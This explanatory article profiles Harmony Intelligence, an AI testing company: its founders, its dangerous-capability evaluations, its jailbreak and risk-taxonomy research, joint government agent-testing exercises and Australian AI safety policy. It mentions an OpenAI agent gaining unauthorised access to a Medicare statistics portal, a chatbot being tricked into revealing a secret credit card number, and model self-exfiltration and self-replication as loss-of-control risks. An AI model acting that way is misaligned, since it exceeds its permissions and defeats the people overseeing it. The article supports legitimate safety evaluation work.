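# Harmony Intelligence: an Australian-American company that tests AI systems and builds AI security tools

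## Who founded Harmony Intelligence and what it set out to do

Harmony Intelligence is a small Australian-American company that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Its founders are Soroush Pour, the chief executive, and Alex Browne, the chief technology officer. Its staff work remotely, with people in Sydney and San Francisco. Its main business was originally testing other companies' AI models for abilities that could help cause a catastrophe, but by 2025 it had shifted to AI tools that find security holes in software.

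### Testing AI models from outside

An evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The tester gives the model a set of tasks, records what it does and scores the result. Many evaluations measure something a customer would want, such as skill at programming. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model could help cause serious harm, for example by hacking or by acting without human control. The tester gives the model a harmless version of the dangerous task, such as breaking into a practice network, and sees how far it gets.

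AI testers work mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because dangerous new abilities usually appear there first. The results matter most when a developer has committed to base a decision on them. On a hiring page from about the time Harmony began, the nonprofit evaluator METR described a commitment in which an AI lab promises in advance that if a model crosses a certain capability threshold, the lab will not train a larger one until its safety measures reach a matching threshold. A test that understates what the model can do can then lead the lab to continue training when it had promised to stop.

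Red-teaming is looser than evaluation. Testers deliberately attack or misuse a system to find its weaknesses before others do, following whatever line of attack seems to be working. TIME described a large public example from August 2023, when some 4,000 hackers met in Las Vegas and scored points for making chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic break their own rules. The winner got one chatbot to reveal a credit card number it had been told to keep secret. An exercise like this produces a list of things to fix rather than the score that an evaluation normally gives for comparing models.

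Harmony set out to be a third-party evaluator, an organisation that tests AI models it did not build. A lab may want one because it lacks some specialist knowledge. SecureBio, for example, tests models for biological risks. According to its job advert *Software Engineer, AI Safety and Biosecurity*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have cited its evaluations in their model cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and limits. Governments also hire outside organisations. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, reports in *AI Security & Red-Teaming* that it leads a group building tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for the European Union's AI Office.

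The other reason is trust. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, complained in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that nobody forces the labs to work with outside experts and that they "kind of write their own rules". Customers and governments therefore have to take the labs' word for what the tests found. An outside tester reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the lab often chooses and pays the tester and decides how much access to give.

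In *Third-Party Evals*, a short talk about Harmony's first year, Pour (2024) made a similar complaint. He said that evaluations were still voluntary, and that labs would have a proper incentive to do them only if they became mandatory to some degree. He may well be right, though he has a commercial interest in that view because he sells evaluations.

The same talk is the best guide to what the company meant by a good test. Pour wanted evaluations to be consequential, meaning that a bad result would change what people believe about the risk. He thought that many existing evaluations could produce a bad result without anyone learning anything important. He also wanted them to measure what they claim to measure, which is called construct validity. His example was the human baseline, the score that people get on the same test, which is needed to interpret a model's score. If a model answers most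 of the questions in an exam on computer hacking, that is alarming if few people could do as well, but much less so if an ordinary programmer with a search engine gets the same mark.

Pour says much of the remaining work is software engineering. The tester has to start many virtual machines (computers simulated in software) and wipe them between runs so that one attempt can't affect the next. This helps explain why two software engineers thought they could contribute to the field.

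### The founders

The main source for the founders' careers is Harmony Intelligence's March 2025 press release announcing its seed funding. Pour and Browne met at Duke University in North Carolina and later worked together at Plaid, whose software connects financial apps to bank accounts. Both were among its first 20 employees. Pour set up Plaid's first cybersecurity team, which dealt with attempted network breaches and with credential stuffing, where an attacker tries passwords stolen from one site on another. He was later head of technology at Vow, an Australian company that grows meat from animal cells, where he led a product research and development team of 35. Browne was a tech lead at 0x Labs, a blockchain company, and at Edge Analytics, and built machine learning systems for customers including Google X.

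Two staff directory profiles, The Org's *Soroush J. Pour* and *Alex Browne*, add some detail. Pour took a degree in mechanical engineering, and Browne finished a dual degree in electrical engineering and computer science in 2014. Browne was also lead engineer at the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken and co-founded several small ventures. One of these, Fireplace Labs, also appears in Pour's profile, so the two had probably worked together there too. There is a minor discrepancy over Browne's job at 0x, which the directory lists as "Engineer in Residence" and the press release as tech lead. Profiles of this kind tend to rest on what people write about themselves, so they add little independent support where they agree with the press release.

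Pour explained his move from cultured meat to AI in an interview with The Australian, which Stockhead's *Australian AI hacking helper attracts big investors* reprinted in 2025. Six or seven years earlier, he had thought he could do the most good by working on climate change and sustainability. But he had followed AI since about 2014, and he came to think that it had reached an inflection point and would soon take over much of the economy. He said he began working on the problem, and eventually started Harmony, because people were "really not ready for it".

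Other evidence supports Pour's story, which is like the ones founders often tell while raising money. His profile on The Org lists a sabbatical devoted to AI safety and a place on ARENA, a course that trains engineers for technical work in the field. He also started a podcast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the full range of human abilities. In the forum post announcing it, *The AGI Show podcast*, he wrote that he worked full-time on AGI alignment, the problem of getting such systems to do what people intend.

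Browne was a guest twice on the podcast *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show with Soroush Pour*. The episode list gives Browne's job both times as machine learning engineer and doesn't mention Harmony, which suggests that the recordings came before the company. The second episode came about four months after the first, because developments in between had led Browne to expect AGI sooner. Both founders had therefore publicly discussed how fast AI was moving, apparently before they had a product to sell. Later guests included Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later wrote with Pour, and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, which published Pour's 2024 talk.

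### When the company began

Sources disagree about the year Harmony Intelligence was founded. The earliest evidence comes from late 2023. A study of jailbreaking, which means getting a chatbot to break its own rules, appeared that November and listed Harmony Intelligence as Pour's affiliation. Scientific American covered the study in December and called Pour the founder of "the AI safety company Harmony Intelligence". The Org lists Browne as co-founder and chief technology officer from December 2023. On 24 October 2024, Pour said the company was one year old, which suggests it was founded in about October 2023.

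However, Airtree, the venture capital firm that led the seed round, gives the founding year as 2024 on its portfolio page for Harmony Intelligence, and so does the jobs directory Built In.

The evidence for 2023 is stronger, because a journalist and a scientific paper could not have named the company before it existed in some form, while a directory entry is often filled in later and from memory. The two dates could both be right if Pour was using the name in autumn 2023 and the founders registered the company, or began to work on it together, some months later. Scientific American's use of "founder" rather than "co-founder" weakly supports this. An entry in a company register would settle the legal date, but neither Pour nor Airtree gives a registered name to look up. Preqin's financial database has an entry for *Harmony Intelligence Inc*, but it covers an American firm established in 2025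 that automates office workflows, which appears to be a different business with the same name. Autumn 2023 is therefore the best date for the start of the work, and the date of incorporation remains unknown.

### The first stated purpose

Harmony's fullest early statement of its purpose is *Harmony Intelligence is Hiring*, a recruitment notice on the forum LessWrong for a founding research engineer. The person hired would measure dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biosecurity, persuasion and manipulation, and "self-exfiltration and self-replication". A model exfiltrates itself if it copies its own files out of the developer's computers, and it replicates if it then sets up working copies elsewhere. Evaluators classify these abilities under loss of control because a model that could do both would be very hard to switch off.

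The notice was probably posted between early 2024 and August 2024. It mentions the company's first paper but not its second, which came out that August. James Dao's LessWrong profile, which lists the notice, showed it as one year old in February 2026, but that age is rounded, so the month is a guess.

An August 2024 press release from Australians for AI Safety, *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, similarly described the company as measuring and reducing risks such as election manipulation, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control. By October, Pour still said that the company worked exclusively on catastrophic risks, through evaluations, red-teaming and audits, but its main focus was now cybersecurity and model autonomy, or how well a model can act by itself.

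All of this is the company's own account or close to it. The founders are the best sources on what they intended and how they described their work at a given date, but they are much less reliable on how well the work went. The recruitment notice's claim of a "massively positive reception" for the first paper would be more convincing from a reader, and the 2025 press release's description of Harmony as a trusted evaluator for leading labs and governments would be more convincing from a client. Pour's count of clients in October 2024 (two top AI labs, one major government and one research funder) falls somewhere in between, because it is specific enough to check in principle, but he named none of them.

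### Legal form and size

In the same talk, Pour described Harmony as a "public benefit company", by which he meant that its mission matters as much as returns to shareholders. The usual American term is public benefit corporation, and the best-known version is Delaware's, because many startups incorporate there. Pour did not say where Harmony was registered, so Delaware's rules are only a guide.

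Under those rules the company remains a for-profit business. Its charter must name at least one public benefit, and its directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of others materially affected by the company's conduct. The law does not set how much weight each should get, so directors need not treat them equally. Courts will generally let a decision stand if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and acted within reason. Stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, normally if they together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares, but members of the public who think the company has dropped its mission cannot. The company must report to its stockholders on the benefit every two years but need not publish the report.

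The legal form therefore protects directors who turn down profit for the sake of the mission, and gives them wide discretion over what the mission requires. How wide depends largely on the charter's wording. In a later recruitment text, Harmony Intelligence gave its mission as "the safe flourishing of humanity in a world with ever more advanced AI systems", with preventing cybersecurity risks from AI as its "present focus". If the charter is similarly broad, selling security software would fit it as well as testing frontier models. The 2025 funding announcement does not mention the legal form.

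The company has stayed very small. Pour spoke of "four research engineers" in October 2024, but it is unclear whether that included him and Browne. A photograph with the 2025 newspaper interview shows a team of five: the two founders, Chris Mathwin, Collin Gray and James Dao. Built In also lists five employees but gives no date. Pour works from Sydney, and *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) also gives Sydney in his and Dao's affiliations. The Org places Browne in San Francisco. The company asks everyone to be available from 10pm to 3am Coordinated Universal Time, which is morning in Sydney and afternoon to evening in California.

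## Published research and testing for AI labs and governments

Harmony counts two research papers as its own, both written with people from other organisations. *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) reported that the safeguards on leading chatbots of the time often failed to stop harmful answers. Pour was the only one of its six authors from Harmony. The second paper is part of the AI Risk Repository, a much larger project.

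### The AI Risk Repository

By 2024, researchers, companies and governments had written dozens of lists of AI risks, often using inconsistent terms. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of ten that combined these lists into a free database. Slattery and colleagues released the first version in August 2024, and a journal published an expanded version of the paper in March 2026.

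On 4 April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven servers where researchers post papers before peer review. They wanted documents that proposed a broad classification of AI risks, so they excluded any that covered a single industry, place or type of risk, as well as anything not in English. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their choices and ranked the most promising records first. They planned to stop only when several conditions were met, including that the last 50 records were all irrelevant and that four papers they already knew to be important had appeared. When checking the last condition, they found that the software had ranked one of the four several thousand places down. A different model brought it up within two records. The team then followed citations to and from the papers they had found, and asked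 those papers' authors what was missing.

Next they copied out each risk in its source's own terms. They tried to fit the risks into an existing classification, changed the categories where risks did not fit, and repeated this until the categories were stable. They ended up with two classifications because some sources sorted risks by cause and others by type of harm.

The Causal Taxonomy grew out of a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It classifies harms by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether they are intentional, and whether they arise before or after the system's release. Each category has an "other" option for unclear cases. For example, if someone uses a chatbot to write fake news for political gain, the cause is human and intentional, and the harm comes after release.

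The Domain Taxonomy started from a 2022 classification of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas: discrimination, privacy and information hazards, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, and social and environmental harm. Many risks did not fit, especially those in which an AI system itself fails or pursues the wrong goals, so the team added a seventh domain for them. They also divided the domains into 23 subdomains, and later added a 24th for risks that arise when several AI systems interact. Harmony's work falls mainly under two subdomains. One covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, which 54 per cent of the source documents discussed in the first version. The other covers AI systems that possess dangerous capabilities, which 20 per cent discussed.

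The database has had three major updates since its release. Together they added 31 source documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

| | First version (August 2024) | Journal version (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | 43 | 74 |
| Risks | 777 | 1,725 |
| Subdomains | 23 | 24 |
| Risks attributed to AI systems | 51% | 42% |
| Risks attributed to humans | 34% | 38% |
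| Risks arising after release | 65% | 62% |
| Risks arising before release | 10% | 13% |
| Subdomains in an average document | 7 | 8 |
| Subdomains in the broadest document | 16 | 20 |

The main finding is that most existing lists are very incomplete. An average document covers about a third of the subdomains. In the latest version, only 3 per cent of documents discuss the welfare of AI systems and 7 per cent discuss risks from several systems interacting. The broadest document left out 7 of the 23 subdomains, or about 30 per cent. In 2024 MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, announced the same figure as the share of all the listed risks that the most thorough list missed. That share was probably higher, because a document can mention a subdomain and still miss most of the risks in it.

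The percentages for causes measure how often people who list risks mention each kind, which may have little to do with how likely it is. The share attributed to AI systems fell from 51 to 42 per cent as the database grew, which does not necessarily mean that anything about AI had changed.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge the database's limits. They did not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks affect one another. Usually only one person extracted and coded each risk. Nobody has yet tested whether outsiders and the team would put a new risk in the same category. The team also coded only 1,506 of the 1,725 risks by domain. The database therefore works well as a checklist of risk types, but evaluators can't use it to decide which type to test first.

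Dao and Pour were the two authors from Harmony. The contribution statement in the journal version lists their roles as supervision and reviewing and editing the text. Slattery and three others, from MIT FutureTech, Ready Research and the University of Queensland, collected and analysed the data. The paper also declares Dao's and Pour's jobs at an evaluation company as a potential conflict of interest, and states that this did not affect the design or conclusions. Harmony can fairly call itself a collaborator, but most of the credit for the Repository belongs to others. MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland maintain it, and the MIT researchers have continued to build on it. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), they and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sorted more than 1,000 governance documents by the risks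 and other topics covered.

### The claim of nine citations

In a recruitment text, Harmony Intelligence claims "9 citations" for the two papers in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI risk that 96 experts wrote with the backing of 30 countries.

Its bibliography lists each paper once, so the figure of nine must refer to citations in the text. There are at least three of these, but the total is unconfirmed. A table of risk management methods cites the Repository twice, as an example of a risk taxonomy and of a risk register. A sentence about how easily users get around safeguards cites the 2023 paper along with 15 other sources.

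These three passing references show that the survey's writers knew of the papers and thought them relevant, which is respectable for a company about a year old, but the survey does not rely on either paper's findings at these points. The references are also not fully independent, because Stephen Casper, who co-wrote both papers, belonged to the survey's writing group, and Harmony was one of the survey's industry reviewers.

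### Work for clients

Harmony's client work is much harder to assess than its papers. In October 2024, Pour counted projects for two labs, one major government and one research funder. These projects typically tested a frontier model for one catastrophic risk, most often related to autonomy or hacking. The clients remain unnamed, and the company has not published the results.

The labs' system cards, also called model cards, do not appear to name Harmony, although they sometimes credit outside testers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what developers disclose, includes a system card that credits Pattern Labs with tests of evasion, simulated network attacks, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Harmony's absence is only weak evidence against its account, since a lab may require its contractors to keep their work confidential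 or use a test internally without writing about it.

The lack of published methods is a bigger problem than the lack of names. In its May 2026 guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI warns that a claim about what a model can do is only as strong as the effort to draw that ability out. OpenAI found that the choice of harness, the software that gives the model its tools and passes it the task, could materially change GPT-5.5's measured performance on practice networks for hacking. It wants evaluators who test safeguards to explain which safeguards were in place, how they attacked them, which harness they used, and how much effort or money they allowed.

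None of these details is public for Harmony's projects, so an outsider could not tell whether a model scored low because it was incapable or because the testers had not tried hard enough to bring out its abilities. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a lab changed a decision because of Harmony's findings.

### Pour's rules for a good evaluation

In the absence of results, the rules in Pour's talk are the closest thing to a description of Harmony's methods. They require a consequential question, construct validity (misprinted in the transcript as "contract validity"), a human baseline and reliable software. His example of a consequential result was evidence of a massive change in cybersecurity.

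Pour also advised evaluators to learn what their lab and government clients can manage, and to deliver a smaller test that those clients will use, rather than hold out for a "gold plated version". This is sensible, but it can conflict with his other rules, because a small test often can't answer the question.

An invented example shows how. Suppose that a model solves 24 of 40 hacking tasks, and that people with ordinary tools solve 22. The model scores 60 per cent and the people 55, a gap of 5 percentage points. To estimate how much of this could be luck, treat the tasks as a random sample of all the similar tasks that the tester might have set, and treat the two sets of results as independent. The standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of the chance variation in it, is then

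√(0.60 × 0.40 / 40 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 40) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 percentage points. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval extends two standard errors each way, from 17 points behind the people to 27 points ahead. The test shows no clear gain from the model, though it doesn't rule out a large one either.

More tasks would help, but slowly, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks. The tester would need about 780 tasks for a gap of 5 points to be twice its standard error. If both sides attempt the same 40 tasks, comparing the results task by task may also help, since some tasks are hard for everyone. But even if the model solved every task the people solved and just two more, the gap would be only about one and a half times its standard error.

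Forty tasks can be enough when the difference is large. If the people had solved only 6 of them, the gap would be 45 points, more than four times its standard error. So a small test can meet Pour's standard if the tester looks for a dramatic change, as he recommended, and doesn't read much into a modest one.

Pour called the science of evaluations "really weak" and said it lacked a principled way to choose which risks to measure or to know how well a set of tests had covered them. The Repository helps a little with coverage, but it does not include likelihoods or severities, so testers must use their own judgement to choose which risks to measure.

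### Joint testing exercises

The Australian government provides the best outside confirmation of Harmony's testing work. Australia belongs to the International Network, a group of government AI testing bodies that run joint exercises to compare and improve their methods. It contributed to an exercise on safety across languages, described in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), and to one on AI agents, described in the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The department says it drew on technical expertise for both exercises from researchers at Harmony, Gradient Institute, Mileva Security Labs, the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, and Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO.

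Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the language exercise, which tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. It was also meant to make the results of such tests more consistent. Its top pass rate was probably about 99 per cent, the figure the UK's AI Security Institute later quoted from an earlier exercise on conversations.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives much more detail on the agent exercise. An agent is an AI system that plans, uses tools and carries out tasks. The participants were more interested in how to test agents than in ranking models, so they did not name the models they used. They divided the work into two strands.

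Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, with about 1,200 tools. Two other models judged whether the agents behaved safely, and people checked the judgements. Australia helped validate the English annotations, translate the tasks and annotate the results, and added some measures of its own.

The agents passed only about 40 per cent of the tests in English. This was slightly better than in other languages overall, though in some cases they did worse in English. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one agent and 35 per cent for the other. These rates are far below the 99 per cent from the conversational exercise, but the models, topics and amount of data also differed, so the comparison is only a rough indication that agents are harder to make safe.

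The judge models were also unreliable. One disagreed with the human annotators about 23 per cent of the time and the other about 28 per cent. In most languages they were more lenient than people because they missed nuances and inconsistencies, so relying on them alone would tend to make agents look safer than they were.

The UK led the cybersecurity strand. Testers from the UK, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran two open-source models on Cybench and InterCode, two public sets of hacking tasks. Each model had ten attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. When the testers raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, one model's accuracy fell but the other's changed little. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. One model tended to stop early, while the other continued but made little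 use of the extra tokens.

The models ran into bugs in the virtual machines on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, a more worrying result that supports Pour's emphasis on software. These tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the bugs may have made the models look less capable than they were. UK AISI recommends reading the transcripts to check for this and considering whether to exclude the affected tasks.

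The analysts also used a statistical model that accounts for the structure of the data, because ten attempts at one task provide less information than single attempts at ten different tasks. Treating all attempts as independent would make the results look more certain than they are. The strand covered only two models and a few variations, had little statistical power and was short of time. UK AISI presents its advice as emerging practice and warns that stronger models might benefit from more tokens.

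It is unclear how much of this work Harmony did. The department confirms that the company's researchers supplied expertise, but it does not say who did what, and it gives the same five names for both exercises. Harmony said in its March 2025 press release that it supported the Network "with cybersecurity testing of frontier models". That fits Australia's role in the cybersecurity strand and Harmony's specialism, although Mileva Security Labs could have supplied similar expertise.

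It is not certain which testing the company meant, because its press release came out four months before the agent exercise was published in July 2025. Harmony may have been describing work already under way, or the Network's first joint exercise in November 2024. The department has not said whether it paid for the help, so Australia may or may not be the "major government" that Pour counted among Harmony's partners in October 2024.

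## Harmony's part in Australian AI safety policy

Harmony's most visible policy work was Pour's testimony to the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, which the Australian Senate set up in March 2024 to study what AI would mean for the country. The committee's final report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), lists Pour as a witness in Canberra on 16 August 2024, the same day senators questioned Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He appeared with Greg Sadler, who runs the charity Good Ancestors Policy and speaks for the campaign group Australians for AI Safety.

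Both wanted Australia to create an AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore had already moved to create one. Australia had joined the Seoul Declaration that May, and Australians for AI Safety argued that joining committed the country to doing the same. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, had not said how the government would respond.

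### Pour's case for an institute

Australians for AI Safety quoted the core of Pour's testimony in its press release, presumably choosing the lines that best served its campaign. Pour began by saying that the next generation of models "could pose grave risks to public safety". He then said that Australian businesses and researchers had world-leading skills but got far too little help from their government. If Australia urgently created an institute, he said, it would help build "a powerful new export industry" and give the country a voice abroad. He warned that the results could be catastrophic if the government failed to do what was needed to remove the risks.

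Pour made two arguments, one about safety and one about industry, and either could be wrong even if the other is right. The safety argument has a gap because American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so an Australian institute that found a dangerous one could not stop it alone. Its findings would matter only if the developer or another government acted on them, or if Australia used them to prepare.

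Sadler's charity, Good Ancestors, proposed that the institute evaluate advanced systems, drive research on their safety and work with its counterparts overseas, according to the summary of its submission in *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*. Sadler told the senators that an existing agency would not do, because the National AI Centre's job was to get businesses to adopt AI, which competes with safety. He wanted a separate body on the British model.

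The export argument is harder to judge. The government's 2026 reply to the committee later gave some support to the claim about skills, listing AI evaluation among Australia's leading research capabilities. Australians for AI Safety also pointed to a forecast that the global industry for checking that AI is safe could be worth US$276 billion by 2030. That figure doesn't show how much of the market Australian firms could win, or how an institute would help them. An institute might buy tests from these firms or train people who later join them, but it might equally hire away the few specialists they need and test models for free.

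After the hearing, Good Ancestors and Harmony sent joint written answers to five questions from the senators. The questions covered workers' participation, deepfakes, how to engage the government on AI safety, how Canada's proposed AI law and the European Union's AI Act would apply in Australia, and the funding and structure of a safety institute. David Pocock, an independent senator, asked about the institute. Earlier, when he heard what Britain and Canada spent on theirs, he had said, "That seems very doable to me".

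### The case for compulsory evaluations

In his October 2024 talk, Pour called for evaluations and audits to be mandatory "on some level", which an institute could not achieve by itself. He also said that Harmony talked regularly with policymakers about catastrophic risk.

A government tester without legal powers needs the developer's permission, just as a private one does. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the two companies might not let the UK's institute test their new models. Sadler had held up the UK institute as an example, and it is much larger than Australia's. If even that institute cannot count on access, Pour's point is strong.

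Compulsory audits before release also had public support. They were the second most popular priority for AI policy in a University of Queensland survey that Good Ancestors cited to the committee.

Compulsory evaluation would bring Harmony business, and an institute might become a customer. This is a reason to be more careful with the claims about exports, where Pour's commercial interest was most direct, but it does not make Pour wrong. Sadler's charity also wanted an institute, and it did not sell evaluations. The phrase "on some level" left difficult questions open, including which models the rule would cover, who would choose the evaluator and what would follow from a bad result.

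The Kingston AI Group, which also gave evidence to the inquiry, suggested a less demanding approach. Because most of the industry is overseas, the group wanted an Australian audit body to hold companies to their claims about their products, much as food safety rules do, rather than to a fixed set of legal requirements.

### Objections from industry and the Coalition

The main complaint from industry came in May 2024, three months before Pour testified. Simon Bush, the head of the Australian Information Industry Association, told the committee that Australia ranked second-last in the world for deploying AI. Dudley-Nicholson reported his argument for the news agency AAP in *AI race being lost in climate of fear, inquiry told*. Bush said that Australians were already nervous about AI, and that a long public process about rules to prevent harm had made this worse by creating "a fear and risk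 narrative". He also objected that none of the $39 million for AI in the federal budget would go to industry.

Bush had a point about priorities. Officials who spend time designing rules have less time to help firms use AI, and delay has drawbacks even when nobody is harmed. But his argument works better against broad regulation than against a small testing body. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI Institute, told the same hearing that the biggest risk for Australia was missing out, but he also wanted the government to consider a central AI regulator. Pour tried to satisfy both concerns by promising an export industry.

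In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds, the two senators from the Coalition, the conservative opposition, objected to a general AI law. They accepted that such a law might be needed, but only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. They thought it would inevitably hurt productivity, which was barely growing. But they also called the threat AI posed to Australians' cyber security and privacy unprecedented, and the government's failure to act "a disgrace". Their objection therefore applies more to compulsory evaluations than to an institute.

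### What the committee recommended

The committee published its final report in November 2024. It agreed with Pour that frontier models might have abilities that severely threaten public safety, and called preventing catastrophic uses a key consideration for regulation. But none of its 13 recommendations was for a safety institute. In its chapter on regulation, the committee noted that several participants wanted a body to oversee AI, "such as an AI safety institute". It cited Sadler's testimony and six written submissions, including one from Peter Slattery, who led the AI Risk Repository. It did not cite Pour there, although the appendices list Harmony as a witness and as co-author of the written answers.

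The first three recommendations came closer to what Pour wanted on evaluations. The committee asked for a new law on high-risk uses of AI across the economy, and wanted the law's list of high-risk uses to explicitly include general-purpose models. The government had finished consulting the month before on ten "mandatory guardrails" for high-risk AI, which would have required testing during development and in use. Developers might have been able to meet that requirement with their own tests, without hiring outside evaluators.

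Pocock went further than his colleagues in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (2024), recommending that the government introduce the guardrails in the next sitting period and fund a national AI safety centre in the next federal budget. He wrote that the committee had heard "strong evidence" for such a centre, and quoted Sadler's evidence.

### An institute instead of guardrails

For a year the government did neither. During that time, The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* said Australia was the only signatory of the Seoul Declaration that had not met its commitments. In November 2025 the ministers Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton announced the Australian AI Safety Institute. Their *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* gave its purpose as evaluating new AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on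 risks.

The institute replaced a planned advisory body that was supposed to develop the guardrails, according to Dudley-Nicholson in *AI on a budget*. Pour had wanted both a public tester and compulsory tests. The government had now chosen the tester but dropped the guardrails, its main route to compulsory tests.

The government confirmed the choice in its formal reply to the committee, tabled on 1 April 2026. The Australian Government (2026) answered the recommendations in groups and said that established laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety, would remain the foundation for dealing with AI. The institute would test frontier models, advise ministers and regulators, and work with the international network of government testing bodies, but it would "not be a regulator". Pocock therefore got the safety centre he had proposed, though later than he asked, but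 the government did not adopt the guardrails he wanted.

In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, Hunter Jay, the director of the Sydney AI Safety Space, accused the government of ignoring physical dangers from AI and moving far too slowly, though he hoped the institute would improve matters.

The government gave the institute $29.8 million over four years, or about $7.5 million a year, with only $3.5 million in the first year. Dudley-Nicholson put the UK institute's budget at $120 million a year and the Canadian one's at $50 million over five years. If these are all Australian dollars, the UK spends about 16 times as much as Australia, or roughly six times as much per person, while Canada spends about the same per person as Australia. Pocock complained in a 2026 hearing that the institute's funding was modest compared with both countries, which these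 figures support for the UK but much less for Canada. Ayres replied that the institute would grow, and that its place inside a government department followed the British and Canadian arrangements.

By July 2026 the institute was at work. In a speech to the *AI Safety Forum* in Sydney, Charlton said it had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month of operations. Its staff included people who had worked at the UK institute and Google DeepMind, and it had signed agreements in May to share methods and expertise with the UK and Canada. Charlton described two research projects:

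- With Gradient Institute, a research nonprofit, the institute was studying what goes wrong when many AI agents deal with one another. A false or malicious instruction might spread from agent to agent, for example, without any single company being able to see the whole chain.
- The science agency CSIRO was leading work on how people can oversee and check very capable systems. The Australian and UK institutes were supporting it.

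Charlton did not name Harmony or identify the technical partners for the model tests. Harmony could be one of them, but there is no evidence of this, and no contract or partnership between the company and the institute appears to be public. By then the company's main business was security software, so it may not have sought the work.

Reactions to the speech were mixed. Husic, by then out of the ministry, welcomed the news but said, "We just let 12 months waltz right on past us" (Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young, *'Deceiving' AI tech to be expanded in Australia*). The legal scholar Kimberlee Weatherall thought the government had woken up to the risks but needed more ambition (*Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, 2026).

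### The return of compulsory evaluation

The government changed direction again within months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an online portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 recommendations. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced six obligations for developers of the most advanced models (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*). Developers would have to submit their models to independent evaluation, keep them secure, manage serious risks, report major incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and update their practices as standards change. The government also proposed a new regulator, as the trade publication iTnews reported in *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

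If this becomes law, it will give Pour essentially what he asked for in 2024. Despite the headline of Mills's article, the government has only promised legislation for early 2027 and has not published a bill. It has not decided which developers the rules will cover or what the penalties will be. The effect on a company like Harmony would depend largely on whether private firms could carry out the evaluations or the government kept them for its own institute.

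The Coalition had also become more active. In August 2026 it welcomed a new parliamentary committee on AI, which Hastie, Duniam and Violi called the opposition's own initiative (*Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### The International AI Safety Report

Harmony also had a small part in the International AI Safety Report, a survey of AI risks whose first edition cited Harmony's two papers. The Australian Government's page *International AI safety report 2026* lists Harmony among the second edition's Australian contributors from civil society and industry, along with Gradient Institute, Good Ancestors Policy and the firm Old Ways New. Liming Zhu of CSIRO held Australia's seat on the report's expert advisory panel.

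The government does not say what any of the four contributed. Harmony was an industry reviewer for the first edition, so it most likely commented on drafts of the second. More than 100 experts wrote the 2026 edition, and commenting on drafts would be a much smaller role than writing part of it.

### How much Harmony influenced the outcome

Australia got its institute 15 months after Pour asked for one, but he was one of many people calling for it. More than 40 Australian experts had signed a joint submission in support. Shortly before Pour and Sadler testified at the August hearing, Microsoft's representative Lee Hickin spoke of the value to Australia of joining the international network of institutes. The Seoul Declaration also predated the testimony, and several allies already had institutes that Australia could copy. The government could easily have made the same decision without Pour's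 testimony.

The reasons ministers gave for the institute also don't suggest that Pour influenced the decision. His most distinctive argument was that an institute would create an export industry. Ministers said it would protect Australians and help regulators keep up, and Charlton added that people will use AI more if they trust it. The Medicare incident, rather than anything said in 2024, prompted the plan for compulsory evaluations.

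Pour probably helped the campaign in a more modest way, because he ran a company that tested frontier models, while most advocates of an institute could only describe what such testing would involve. If he had a more specific influence, it most likely came through the joint answer on funding and structure sent to Senator Pocock, who then recommended a funded centre. But Pocock credited Sadler, and the institute's main features closely follow the British and Canadian models: it is a testing team inside a department and has no power to regulate.

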